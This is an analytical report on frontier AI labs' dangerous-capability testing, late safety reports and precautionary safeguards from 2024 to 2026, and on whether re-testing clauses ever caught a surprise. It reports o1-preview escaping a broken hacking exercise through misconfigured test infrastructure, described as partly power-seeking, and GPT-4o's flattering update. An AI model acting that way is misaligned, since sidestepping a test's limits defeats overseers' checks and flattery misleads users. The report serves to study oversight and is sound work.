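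PauseAI's British branch published the lawmakers' letter on 29 August. Its signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that they wanted Google to:

- define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible
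- publish safety reports on a set timeline for every future release
- name the government agencies and other outside parties involved in testing, with exact testing timelines

The first demand would close the "experimental" loophole. The third demand matters most for re-testing clauses, because a dated list of tests would let readers compare what the company did with what its framework required. However, the lawmakers asked for timelines only for tests by outside parties, and Google itself runs most of the tests under the framework.

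Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and stood by its testing and reporting.

### Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.0 and the three-month aim

Google's earlier documents are also hard to match to a testing schedule. Google published hacking test results in its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5. In a footnote to the May 2025 card, it added that Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance had since "increased significantly", probably because of better post-training and agent scaffolding.

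Google could hardly have known about the increase reported in this footnote without testing some version of 1.5 Pro again. The three-month aim in Google DeepMind's first framework was meant to detect improvements of this kind. But Google did not say when it ran the new tests or whether the aim had prompted them. It may only have wanted a fair comparison with its newer models.

The record for Gemini 2.0 is less complete. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an online list, gives 15 April 2025 for the Gemini 2.0 Flash card and 10 April for Flash-Lite, but these may be the dates of updates rather than first publication. The list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released "as an experimental model only". If a company publishes cards only at the production launch, a model that never reaches that stage may not get one. Google did test 2.0 Pro for dangerous capabilities, and included results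 for comparison in the Gemini 2.5 card.

The first framework was in force for 263 days, from 17 May 2024 to 4 February 2025. Three-month intervals counted from the first date would have ended on 17 August and 17 November. A third would have ended on 17 February, after the company had replaced the three-month figure with "regularly", so two rounds of tests would have been enough.

The new tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro and the tests on Gemini 2.0 could be those two rounds, but nobody outside Google can tell without dates. The calculation also favors the critics, because the framework set only an aim, and three months of fine-tuning progress may not equal three calendar months.

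The record for early 2025 is no clearer, as Google's May card referred to the "next regular testing interval" without giving its length. It is therefore not possible to verify whether the three-month aim was met in 2024, and after 4 February 2025 there was no published number to check against.

### OpenAI's late system cards

OpenAI's longest delay of this kind exceeded Google's. The company announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published the system card on 8 August. It released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February. TIME reported the second gap as 22 days, but the dates are 23 days apart.

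| Release | Release date | First dangerous-capability results in a card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first public version | 25 March 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 34 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 6 May 2025 | 9 May 2025 | 3 days |

OpenAI summarized its GPT-4o tests on the day it announced the model. It said that it had evaluated the model under its Preparedness Framework and that no category scored above medium risk, its limit for release. Readers could not check the rating until OpenAI published its card 87 days later, but the claim was specific enough that the card could contradict it. Google published nothing comparable about Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March.

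OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing" before launching deep research. It first offered the tool only to subscribers on its most expensive individual plan, and published the system card when it extended access to others. This was closer to a limited release than Google's, although the early subscribers were still members of the public.

Grok 4 was a worse case in 2025 than the reports that came a few weeks late. xAI released the model in July and still had not published any safety report for it when the lawmakers published their letter.

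### What a late report proves

The tests in a safety report must have taken place after the tested version was created and no later than the day the report was published. For example, Google did not say when it re-tested the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for cybersecurity, but it must have done so by 9 May, at most three days after releasing it.

The longer a safety report is delayed after release, the less a reader can tell about when the tests were run. If a card comes out on release day, its tests must have been finished by then. The first results for Gemini 2.5 Pro could have come from tests run before the release or at any time in the next 34 days. For GPT-4o, the gap was 87 days, or almost three months. If a rule required testing every three months, a reader could not tell from a report delayed that long whether its tests belonged to the round due before the release or to the next one.

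A late report may also combine old and new results. In the May card, Google replaced the March version's scores for deceptive alignment with scores from improved tests, and recalculated its scores for AI research with a method developed by METR. Both changes probably made the card more accurate, but some of the published results now differ from whatever Google's managers saw when they approved the release.

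Google has sometimes made the order of events clearer. In its May 2025 blog post *Gemini 2.5*, Google said it was "taking extra time" for frontier safety evaluations before widely releasing Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode. The model cards for Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro are dated 1 August and 18 November 2025, the same days Google released the systems themselves.

A company can publish the dates of its tests even when it has good reason to delay the full report, such as the need to remove details that would help an attacker. On 25 March, Google could have stated when it last ran its framework tests, on which version, and when the next round was due, without disclosing any results.

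## Safeguards activated as a precaution

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each applied stronger safeguards to a new AI system without finding that it had crossed a capability threshold. Their tests could no longer show that the systems were safely below the threshold. Google's tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro had also given an early warning about cyberattacks.

| System | Reason for testing | What remained uncertain | What changed | Had the developer expected it? |
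|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Marked improvement over Gemini 2.0 Pro | Whether a model would soon reach the cyberattack CCL | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Launch | Whether it could significantly help people with basic training obtain biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Yes, in February |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Launch | Whether it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Safeguards for "High" capability | Probably |
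| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Checks before a wider release | Whether it had reached the CBRN CCL | Additional safeguards | Unclear |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Launch | Whether it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Safeguards for "High" capability | Yes |

### The burden of proof

Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold or treat the model as having reached it. In the second case, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and confirm that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4. If the safeguards were not ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If those were also impossible, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights.

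The rule matters because tests can be inconclusive. A rule-out test covers basic skills that a dangerous model would need, so failing it is reassuring. For example, a model that cannot answer questions about standard laboratory methods is unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it is evidence of danger. Rule-in tests usually require long trials with people, so many models will pass the rule-out test before anyone can establish whether they would pass the rule-in test.

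Anthropic foresaw this in a footnote to the 2024 policy, warning of a possibly "substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

Applying safeguards in that period makes sense if they cost much less than the harm they could prevent. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *H* the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, and *C* their cost. They are worth applying if *pH > C*, or *p > C/H*. If the harm is 100 times the cost, any probability above 1% is enough.

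A model that Anthropic places under ASL-3 as a precaution gets the same safeguards as one that has reached the ASL-3 threshold, but the precautionary decision is provisional. Anthropic could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it was below the threshold.

### What Anthropic had forecast

In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic judged that the model was far enough below the CBRN threshold to need only ASL-2 safeguards, but saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

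This forecast came partly from an uplift trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Outside participants scored 24% on average without a model and 50% with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic employees scored 27% without it and 57% with it. One employee who used the model scored 91%, but every plan contained critical failures. On a long virology task, the model scored 69.7%. Anthropic would rule out ASL-3 below 50% and rule it in above 80%.

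After that release, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protection even if it had not established that the model needed it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to be ready before the safeguards became necessary and expected to improve them through use. The tests on Opus 4 therefore supported a decision that Anthropic had largely made already.

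In its announcement, Anthropic described the activation as proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But the policy also required the safeguards if the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so the Opus 4 results made ASL-3 mandatory.

### The biology tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons because of their potential to cause a pandemic. These were the main tests for ASL-3:

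| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8x; significant additional risk from 5x | 2.53x | 1.70x |
| First long virology task | Below 0.50 rules out ASL-3; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Below 0.50 rules out ASL-3; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
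| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A complete, workable design for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| Laboratory skills questions | Human level in all four subjects | Reached in three | Not reached |

In the uplift trial, groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Opus 4 group 63% and the Sonnet 4 group 42%. Uplift is the score with the model divided by the score without it, so it was about 2.5 for Opus 4.

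The measured uplift was below the 2.8x that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out ASL-3. This was a sensible reading of a small trial, because the uplift would have been 2.8x if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%.

The card gives margins of 13 percentage points for the control and Opus 4 groups and 11 for the Sonnet 4 group. If these are standard deviations between participants, and each group had nine people, the approximate 95% ranges for the uplift are 1.8x to 3.6x for Opus 4 and 1.2x to 2.5x for Sonnet 4. The trial would then rule out an uplift of 2.8x for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. If the margins are 95% intervals for the averages, neither model's uplift would be clearly below 2.8x.

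The grading also affected the result. In February, Anthropic had reported an uplift of about 2.1x for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte then updated its grading scheme, which reduced the figure to 1.53x, but Anthropic kept the 2.8x limit. If the change had the same proportional effect on Opus 4, its uplift under the old scheme would have been about 3.5x, well above that limit, though the effect may have differed between models.

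No model could have met the 5x criterion in this trial, because the control score was 25% and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4x. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as a sign of significant risk. This may refer to the 80% average score it had specified for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which a model could reach.

The clearest warning came from the first virology task, on which Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that was supposed to rule in ASL-3. Anthropic later gave the score as 0.84. It said the virology scores increased its concern, but did not conclude that the model had crossed the ASL-3 capability threshold. Other evidence was more reassuring. Opus 4 did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the questions about biological weapons, although Anthropic considered the grading of that test unreliable, and every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors.

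Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the weapon acquisition process, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, which concerned help for state weapons programmes. The model scored 0.45 on questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference well within the margin of error. An expert who questioned Opus 4 for two days found it unlikely to give specialists a worrying amount of help.

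### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but kept it under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 gave people less help in the uplift trial, and Deloitte found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic had already released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, so treating a similar model the same way was at least consistent.

The evidence for Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 was not clear-cut. Both of the model's virology scores were above 0.50, too high to rule out ASL-3. Anthropic noted that the model was below the level that would rule ASL-3 in, but this reverses the burden of proof in its policy, which required evidence that a model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic had also run the uplift trial on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. It planned more testing but did not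 expect the results to change its decision.

Anthropic was probably right about Sonnet 4, because the expert assessment and the uplift trial both supported its conclusion. But it reached that conclusion by weighing the tests against each other, and a strict reading of the virology criteria would not have settled the question.

### What ASL-3 added

The new safeguards on the use of Opus 4 were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections across many questions. Someone planning a biological attack would need help with a long series of problems, so a trick that worked once would be of limited use. Anthropic therefore added several layers of protection:

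- **Classifiers:** Separate language models check what users ask and what Claude answers, and can block an answer in real time. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden and permitted requests. At first they covered only biological weapons.
- **Later monitoring:** Slower and more accurate systems look for harmful conversations that the classifiers missed.
- **Searches for weaknesses:** Anthropic pays outside researchers who report universal jailbreaks, and has specialist firms look for them on public forums and black markets.
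- **Repairs:** When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic generates many similar examples and retrains the classifiers on them, aiming to do so within days or weeks.

Vetted organisations could obtain exemptions from some classifiers for legitimate scientific work. The new safeguards blocked all the harmful answers when Anthropic repeated its biology-related prompts. But those prompts were simple, and outside researchers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it has fixed.

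ASL-3 also required stronger protection against theft of the weights, since a thief could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them out would take more than eleven days, which gives security staff time to notice.

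On 14 May, days before the release, Anthropic narrowed what the ASL-3 security standard had to cover. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic, the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Full protection against a skilled employee is very hard, so the change may have been realistic, but it also made the standard easier to meet shortly before Anthropic first applied it.

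### ChatGPT agent and the accumulation of small gains

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, operate a browser and run code to complete long tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High capability for biological risk, which means it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" of this ability. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and the new system was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model across the threshold.

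This reasoning addresses a weakness in OpenAI's surprise clause, since a series of small, expected gains could reach a threshold without the clause applying. OpenAI noticed the accumulated gains here because it compared the system with the threshold as well as with its predecessor.

The test results were mixed:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40%.
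- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it had the best score of any model OpenAI tested, but was still below the median expert's 42%.
- On questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, found that the agent was roughly as good as OpenAI's o3 model on most tasks but better at those that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very difficult questions of this kind, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the newer system. Even with o3's 15% success rate, the agent would get at least four right about 5% of the time. The result suggests an improvement, but ten questions are too few to measure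 it.

A technical problem also affected two other sets of SecureBio's tests. The agent began to answer after a single short reasoning step instead of working through a long series of actions, and it scored below o3. These results are therefore weak evidence of what the agent could do when it worked properly.

Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They found that beginners would still need laboratory skills and critical judgement, and that the real threat would come from a resourceful novice willing to persist. Some of the agent's mistakes could have led even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work.

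OpenAI's definition of High concerned novices, so the experts' findings did not settle whether the agent qualified. OpenAI classified it as High anyway, without definitive evidence. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, recommends that decision as an example for other developers.

### GPT-5 and organisational readiness

Three weeks later, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although it again lacked definitive evidence and described the model as still on the cusp of that level. This time, it applied the safeguards mainly "to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable.

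The tests gave little sign of progress since o3, which OpenAI had released in April without classifying it as High. SecureBio ran each benchmark ten times on the reasoning version of GPT-5 and obtained these average scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
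| Very difficult biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

OpenAI also wrote a new test with 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point, or between one and two questions. If GPT-5's biology scores were high enough to require High safeguards, o3's would have been too.

Developers test "helpful-only" models, which they train not to refuse requests, to find out what an attacker might obtain. These tests can understate what a developer's best system can do. On the human pathogens benchmark, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored 42.9%, about 11 points below the ordinary version. Anthropic had a similar result with Opus 4, whose final version outscored the helpful-only ones on the first virology task. Testing both versions is therefore safer.

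OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High even when it ran without parallel computation, in which a model works on several lines of reasoning at once. It also ran the biology tests on GPT-5 Pro, which uses this technique, because extra computation might raise the scores of a model so close to the threshold. With safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer biology tests.

### Google's alert thresholds

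Google responded to Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyberattack alert in its June 2025 technical report. Although the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google planned to test its models' hacking abilities more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

Google DeepMind had written in its framework only that it "may" test more often, but after the alert it committed to doing so. This is the most direct link in these cases between a test result and a new testing schedule, though Google published neither the old interval nor the new one. Google had been right that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL), but it is unclear whether it had expected the alert.

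The case of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was closer to that of Opus 4. In this mode, the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google had delayed its wide release for extra safety tests. In the model card of 1 August, Google reported that the system had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to reach the early alert threshold. The company could not say with confidence whether the system had reached the CCL, so it added safeguards as a precaution.

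In the spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro's CBRN results had been below the alert threshold. Deep Think belonged to the same model family, so much of the change probably came from better reasoning and more computation at inference, as with o1.

### How much the tests decided

These decisions can be read as evidence that the policies worked. The developers activated safeguards before they had proof that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since that proof might have come only after an attack. Anthropic had forecast the problem three months ahead and had safeguards ready when its tests became inconclusive. Without them, it would have had to delay Opus 4, restrict it or release it in breach of its policy.

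Similar test results did not always lead to similar decisions, because the decisions depended on how managers weighed the results. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 with a virology score in the inconclusive range. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High but not o3, though the two were about equally capable in biology. Opus 4 exceeded one limit meant to rule in ASL-3 but stayed within another meant to indicate acceptable risk.

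Developers also set aside some of the tests that their models passed. All of Anthropic's recent models had beaten the experts' average on the virology questions with images, so Anthropic considered that test saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between models. It did the same with a programming task after Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, both above the 20% limit. A saturated test cannot show that a model is safe, and each retired test leaves the developer with less evidence for ruling out a danger. Under a strict burden of proof, this should make stronger safeguards more likely.

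The rule worked for Opus 4 in the sense that Anthropic applied stricter safeguards while still unsure whether the model needed them. Managers still had to judge when the uncertainty was great enough for the rule to apply, and the availability of safeguards seems to have influenced that judgement. OpenAI was already using its High safeguards for ChatGPT agent when it released GPT-5, so extending them to another model was relatively easy. The rule is harder to apply when a model reaches the uncertain range before its developer has the next level of safeguards ready.

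### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the next threshold

Anthropic came closer to that situation in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5. The model already had ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic had to determine whether it had crossed either of two higher thresholds. AI R&D-4 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and CBRN-4 concerned substantial help for a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

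Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had crossed neither threshold, but that confidently ruling them out was "becoming increasingly difficult". On AI research, Anthropic could easily rule out the threshold for models below certain benchmark scores, but Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those scores. The company therefore also relied on a survey of 18 employees who were among the model's heaviest users for programming. None thought it could fully replace a junior researcher. Anthropic expected the model to struggle with collaboration and with staying on course over several weeks, but thought a model with very good scaffolding might not be far from the threshold.

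The employees knew the work well, and their unanimous answer is meaningful evidence. But it is much harder for an outsider to check than a benchmark score, and the employees worked for the company whose release depended on the result.

To avoid future arguments over exactly when a model crosses AI R&D-4, Anthropic then promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Each report would argue in detail that the risk from a model pursuing harmful aims of its own was acceptable. Crossing AI R&D-4 would require such an argument and ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.5 already had. Instead of writing a full report for Opus 4.5 itself, Anthropic relied on its earlier report on Opus 4 and on a preliminary audit, which found less misaligned behaviour than in other recent frontier models.

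By contrast, Anthropic did not treat Opus 4.5 as though it had crossed the CBRN-4 threshold. In a trial with experts, the model was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models and led to fewer critical errors, but the resulting laboratory procedures still would not have worked. Anthropic admitted that its case for ruling out the threshold was "less clear" than it would have liked, partly because it had limited information about state weapons programmes. It promised more work on threat models, tests and safeguards.

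This is hard to reconcile with the decision on Opus 4, when doubt had been enough to justify the next level of safeguards. Anthropic may have had less doubt this time, since a model must be much more capable to help a state programme than to help a novice. But precaution would also have required far more of Anthropic for CBRN-4, which called for protections beyond ASL-3, than for AI R&D-4, where it meant writing a report.

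Anthropic kept its promise with the next major model, Claude Opus 4.6, publishing a sabotage risk report on 10 February 2026 while maintaining that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It acknowledged that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The reports made the threshold decision less important, but Anthropic still had to judge which models "clearly" exceeded Opus 4.5 and whether its argument about the risk was good enough.

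## Whether any clause caught an unexpected capability

No public case from 2023 to 2025 clearly shows a re-testing clause revealing a dangerous ability the developer had not expected. Most of the tests behind the precautionary decisions of 2025 took place before a launch, and the developers had forecast several of the results. The clearest surprises emerged in other ways.

For a case to count as a catch, it has to meet four conditions:

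- **Cause:** A re-evaluation clause, and not a planned launch, led to the test. If the company would have run the same test anyway, the clause made no difference.
- **Surprise:** The result exceeded what the developer had said it expected. Otherwise the test only confirmed a forecast.
- **Priority:** Nobody outside the company had found the ability first.
- **Consequence:** The company changed a decision because of the result, for example about safeguards, release or the testing schedule.

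| Case | Cause | Surprise | Priority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late round of tests, 2024 | Yes | None reported | Nothing to find, as far as is known | None reported |
| New hacking tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | None reported |
| o1-preview and the broken exercise, September 2024 | No, tests before launch | Partly | Yes | Risk rating unchanged |
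| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | No | Yes | No, users complained | Yes, OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyberattack alert | Possibly | Unclear | Yes | Yes, more frequent tests |
| Claude Opus 4 | No, launch | No, forecast in February | Yes | Stronger safeguards, mostly decided beforehand |
| ChatGPT agent | No, launch | No, public warning in June | Yes | Yes, stronger safeguards |
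| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | No, checks before wider release | Unclear | Yes | Yes, stronger safeguards |
| GPT-5 | No, launch | No | Yes | Yes, stronger safeguards |

None of the nine cases is known to meet all four conditions. The conditions are strict, but dropping any one of them would still leave no confirmed catch. For example, without the requirement about the cause, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think still wouldn't be confirmed catches, because it is unclear whether Google expected their results.

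Four weeks before ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI warned that it expected later models to be more likely to help people develop biological weapons (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*). Its decision to treat the agent as High capability was consistent with that forecast.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the closest case to a clause catching an unexpected capability. Google said it tested the model because of its marked improvement, and it responded by testing more often when the model reached the alert threshold. But Google may have planned the initial tests because it was launching the model. It didn't publish a prediction about the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the result was unexpected.

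### A broken exercise and a flattering chatbot

OpenAI found one of the best-known surprises of 2024 while testing o1-preview before its release. In one hacking exercise, a bug had kept the target system from starting. The model searched the test network for the target and found that a configuration mistake had given it access to the software running the exercises. It used that software to start a new copy of the target and obtain the hidden text, without solving the exercise as intended.

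OpenAI called o1-preview's behaviour benign and the kind of troubleshooting it expected from its models. It also saw elements of power-seeking, because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. The test environment's security did not depend on the barrier that the model got around. OpenAI kept the model's cybersecurity rating at low.

The route the model took was more surprising than its underlying skill. The incident is better evidence for reading test transcripts closely than for any testing interval, because a score alone would probably have shown only a solved exercise, or nothing unusual.

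The GPT-4o case concerned behaviour, and ordinary users noticed it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update that made the model excessively flattering and more likely to validate users' doubts and encourage impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread complaints. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

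OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and decided to trust the positive results.

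The flattery was not a failure of OpenAI's re-testing clause, because the company's framework, then nine days old, covered updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and flattery is a tendency rather than a dangerous capability. But small changes could also combine to raise a dangerous capability. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and it said its checks for catastrophic risk applied to "potentially frontier models". It is unclear how many of the five updates went through those checks.

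After the incident, OpenAI concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

### Re-tests of models already on sale

A test of a model released months earlier would be the best evidence that a clause requiring re-testing at set intervals was working, because a launch could not have prompted the test. Developers published new results for released models, but none appears to have disclosed between 2023 and 2025 that such a test had raised a model's risk classification.

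Google's new tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro found much better hacking performance than before, but Google reported no change in classification. OpenAI's scores for o1-preview also rose. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that the final version solved none of the college-level hacking exercises and 7.3% of the professional ones. In the o1 card that December, it reported 25% and 16% for o1-preview. OpenAI may have used different exercises or better elicitation, so the difference does not prove that the model had changed. The cybersecurity rating was low both times.

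The one reported reclassification of a released model lowered its risk rating. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI made this change to GPT-5's rating in autumn 2025, although employees had continued to find problematic answers after the model's release. It is unclear whether new tests prompted the decision. The rating had been precautionary from the start, so better evidence could have justified lowering it, but the problematic answers are a reason for caution about the safeguards.

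OpenAI's rules allowed a rating to go up or down. The Decoder noted that the 2025 framework lets the company reopen an assessment when new data surfaces. One rating did go up later, though before the model's release. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, says that further tests led the company to rate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already warned that Astra might reach that level, so this was not a surprise either.

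### Why a catch is hard to demonstrate

The companies did not publish most of their forecasts. The few that Anthropic published were informal, and some were vague. For example, its forecast of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards was compatible with either outcome. Its 2024 estimates for Claude 3 Opus were better because they contained numbers. Few people would call it a surprise if the model had reached a warning score that staff had given a 30% chance, but most would if staff had given it a 2% chance.

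Frequent launches also meant that the interval clauses were seldom needed to prompt testing. Anthropic tested every major model it launched in 2025, so any unexpected capability would have turned up in those tests, and outsiders could not have told whether the clause would have led to the same tests.

Some re-tests may also have caught unexpected capabilities without the public knowing. If a re-test revealed a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, the developer might retrain the model, delay it or cancel its release, and the public would see only a later release or none at all.

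Weak elicitation can hide an ability altogether. This happened in some of Anthropic's 2024 tests, which omitted basic techniques, and in METR's work on o1-preview. OpenAI reported in its September 2024 system card that METR had the model for less than a week and could not put a confident upper limit on its abilities. Small changes to the scaffolding had substantially improved its performance, and few of its remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits.

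Grading errors can also hide a capability. In 2026, Anthropic said that its grading of the Cybench hacking challenges had wrongly marked some successful attempts as failures. Some of its earlier scores may therefore have been too low.

OpenAI designed its elicitation under the 2025 framework to detect whether a model had reached a threshold. A test that only detects this would not show whether a model still below the threshold had improved much faster than expected.

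### What a record without catches allows

The absence of a known catch is weak evidence because so few tests are known to have resulted from a clause. Suppose that each re-test has the same probability *p* of producing a catch, and that the tests are independent. The chance of no catch in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

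If ten independent re-tests had all found no unexpected capability, the true rate of such findings could still be as high as about 26%, and the public record does not establish that ten independent re-tests took place.

| Number of re-tests without a catch | What the number represents | 95% upper bound on the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic's late round in 2024 | 95% |
| 6 | A generous count of deadlines in 2023 and 2024 | 39% |
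| 10 | Hypothetical | 26% |
| 29 | Hypothetical | 10% |

The late round that Anthropic disclosed in its self-review is the only one in these cases that a developer has explicitly linked to its testing interval. The count of six assumes that Anthropic met all four of its three-month deadlines under the 2023 policy and that Google DeepMind completed two rounds under its first framework. It excludes OpenAI's tests during training because OpenAI has not published how many it ran.

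A single test without a catch puts almost no limit on how likely a clause is to catch an unexpected capability. Even after six such tests, the chance could still be one in three per test. A company testing once a quarter would need more than seven years without a catch to bring the upper bound on that chance below 10%.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because the tests were probably not independent. The same teams used similar methods on successive versions of related models, so tests that missed a capability in one round were likely to miss it in the next. A standard correction for correlated observations divides *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two observations. If *ρ* were 0.5, six tests would count as about 1.7 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 39% to about 83%. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has published the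 data needed to estimate *ρ*.

The calculation also assumes that none of the six rounds revealed an unexpected capability, which is uncertain because Anthropic and Google did not publish full results for every round. And the rate may vary between models. A weak model has fewer dangerous abilities to find, so an uneventful round in 2024 is a poor guide to what re-testing a much stronger model under the same clause would reveal.

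A low catch rate could also mean that few models have dangerous abilities their developers don't expect, or that tests often miss those abilities. Let *q* be the chance that a model has such an ability, and *s* the chance that a test finds it if it exists. Ignoring the other conditions, the catch rate is *qs*. If *q* were 20% and *s* were 50%, the catch rate would be 10%, and six independent tests would more often than not find nothing. A record with no catches therefore doesn't rule out that some of the models had such abilities.

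### Whether a clause can be useful without a catch

Defenders of these clauses can reasonably argue that they serve other purposes besides catching surprises. A company that knows it must test again soon has a reason to prepare safeguards in advance. Regular tests also provide the baseline scores needed to tell whether a new score is unusual.

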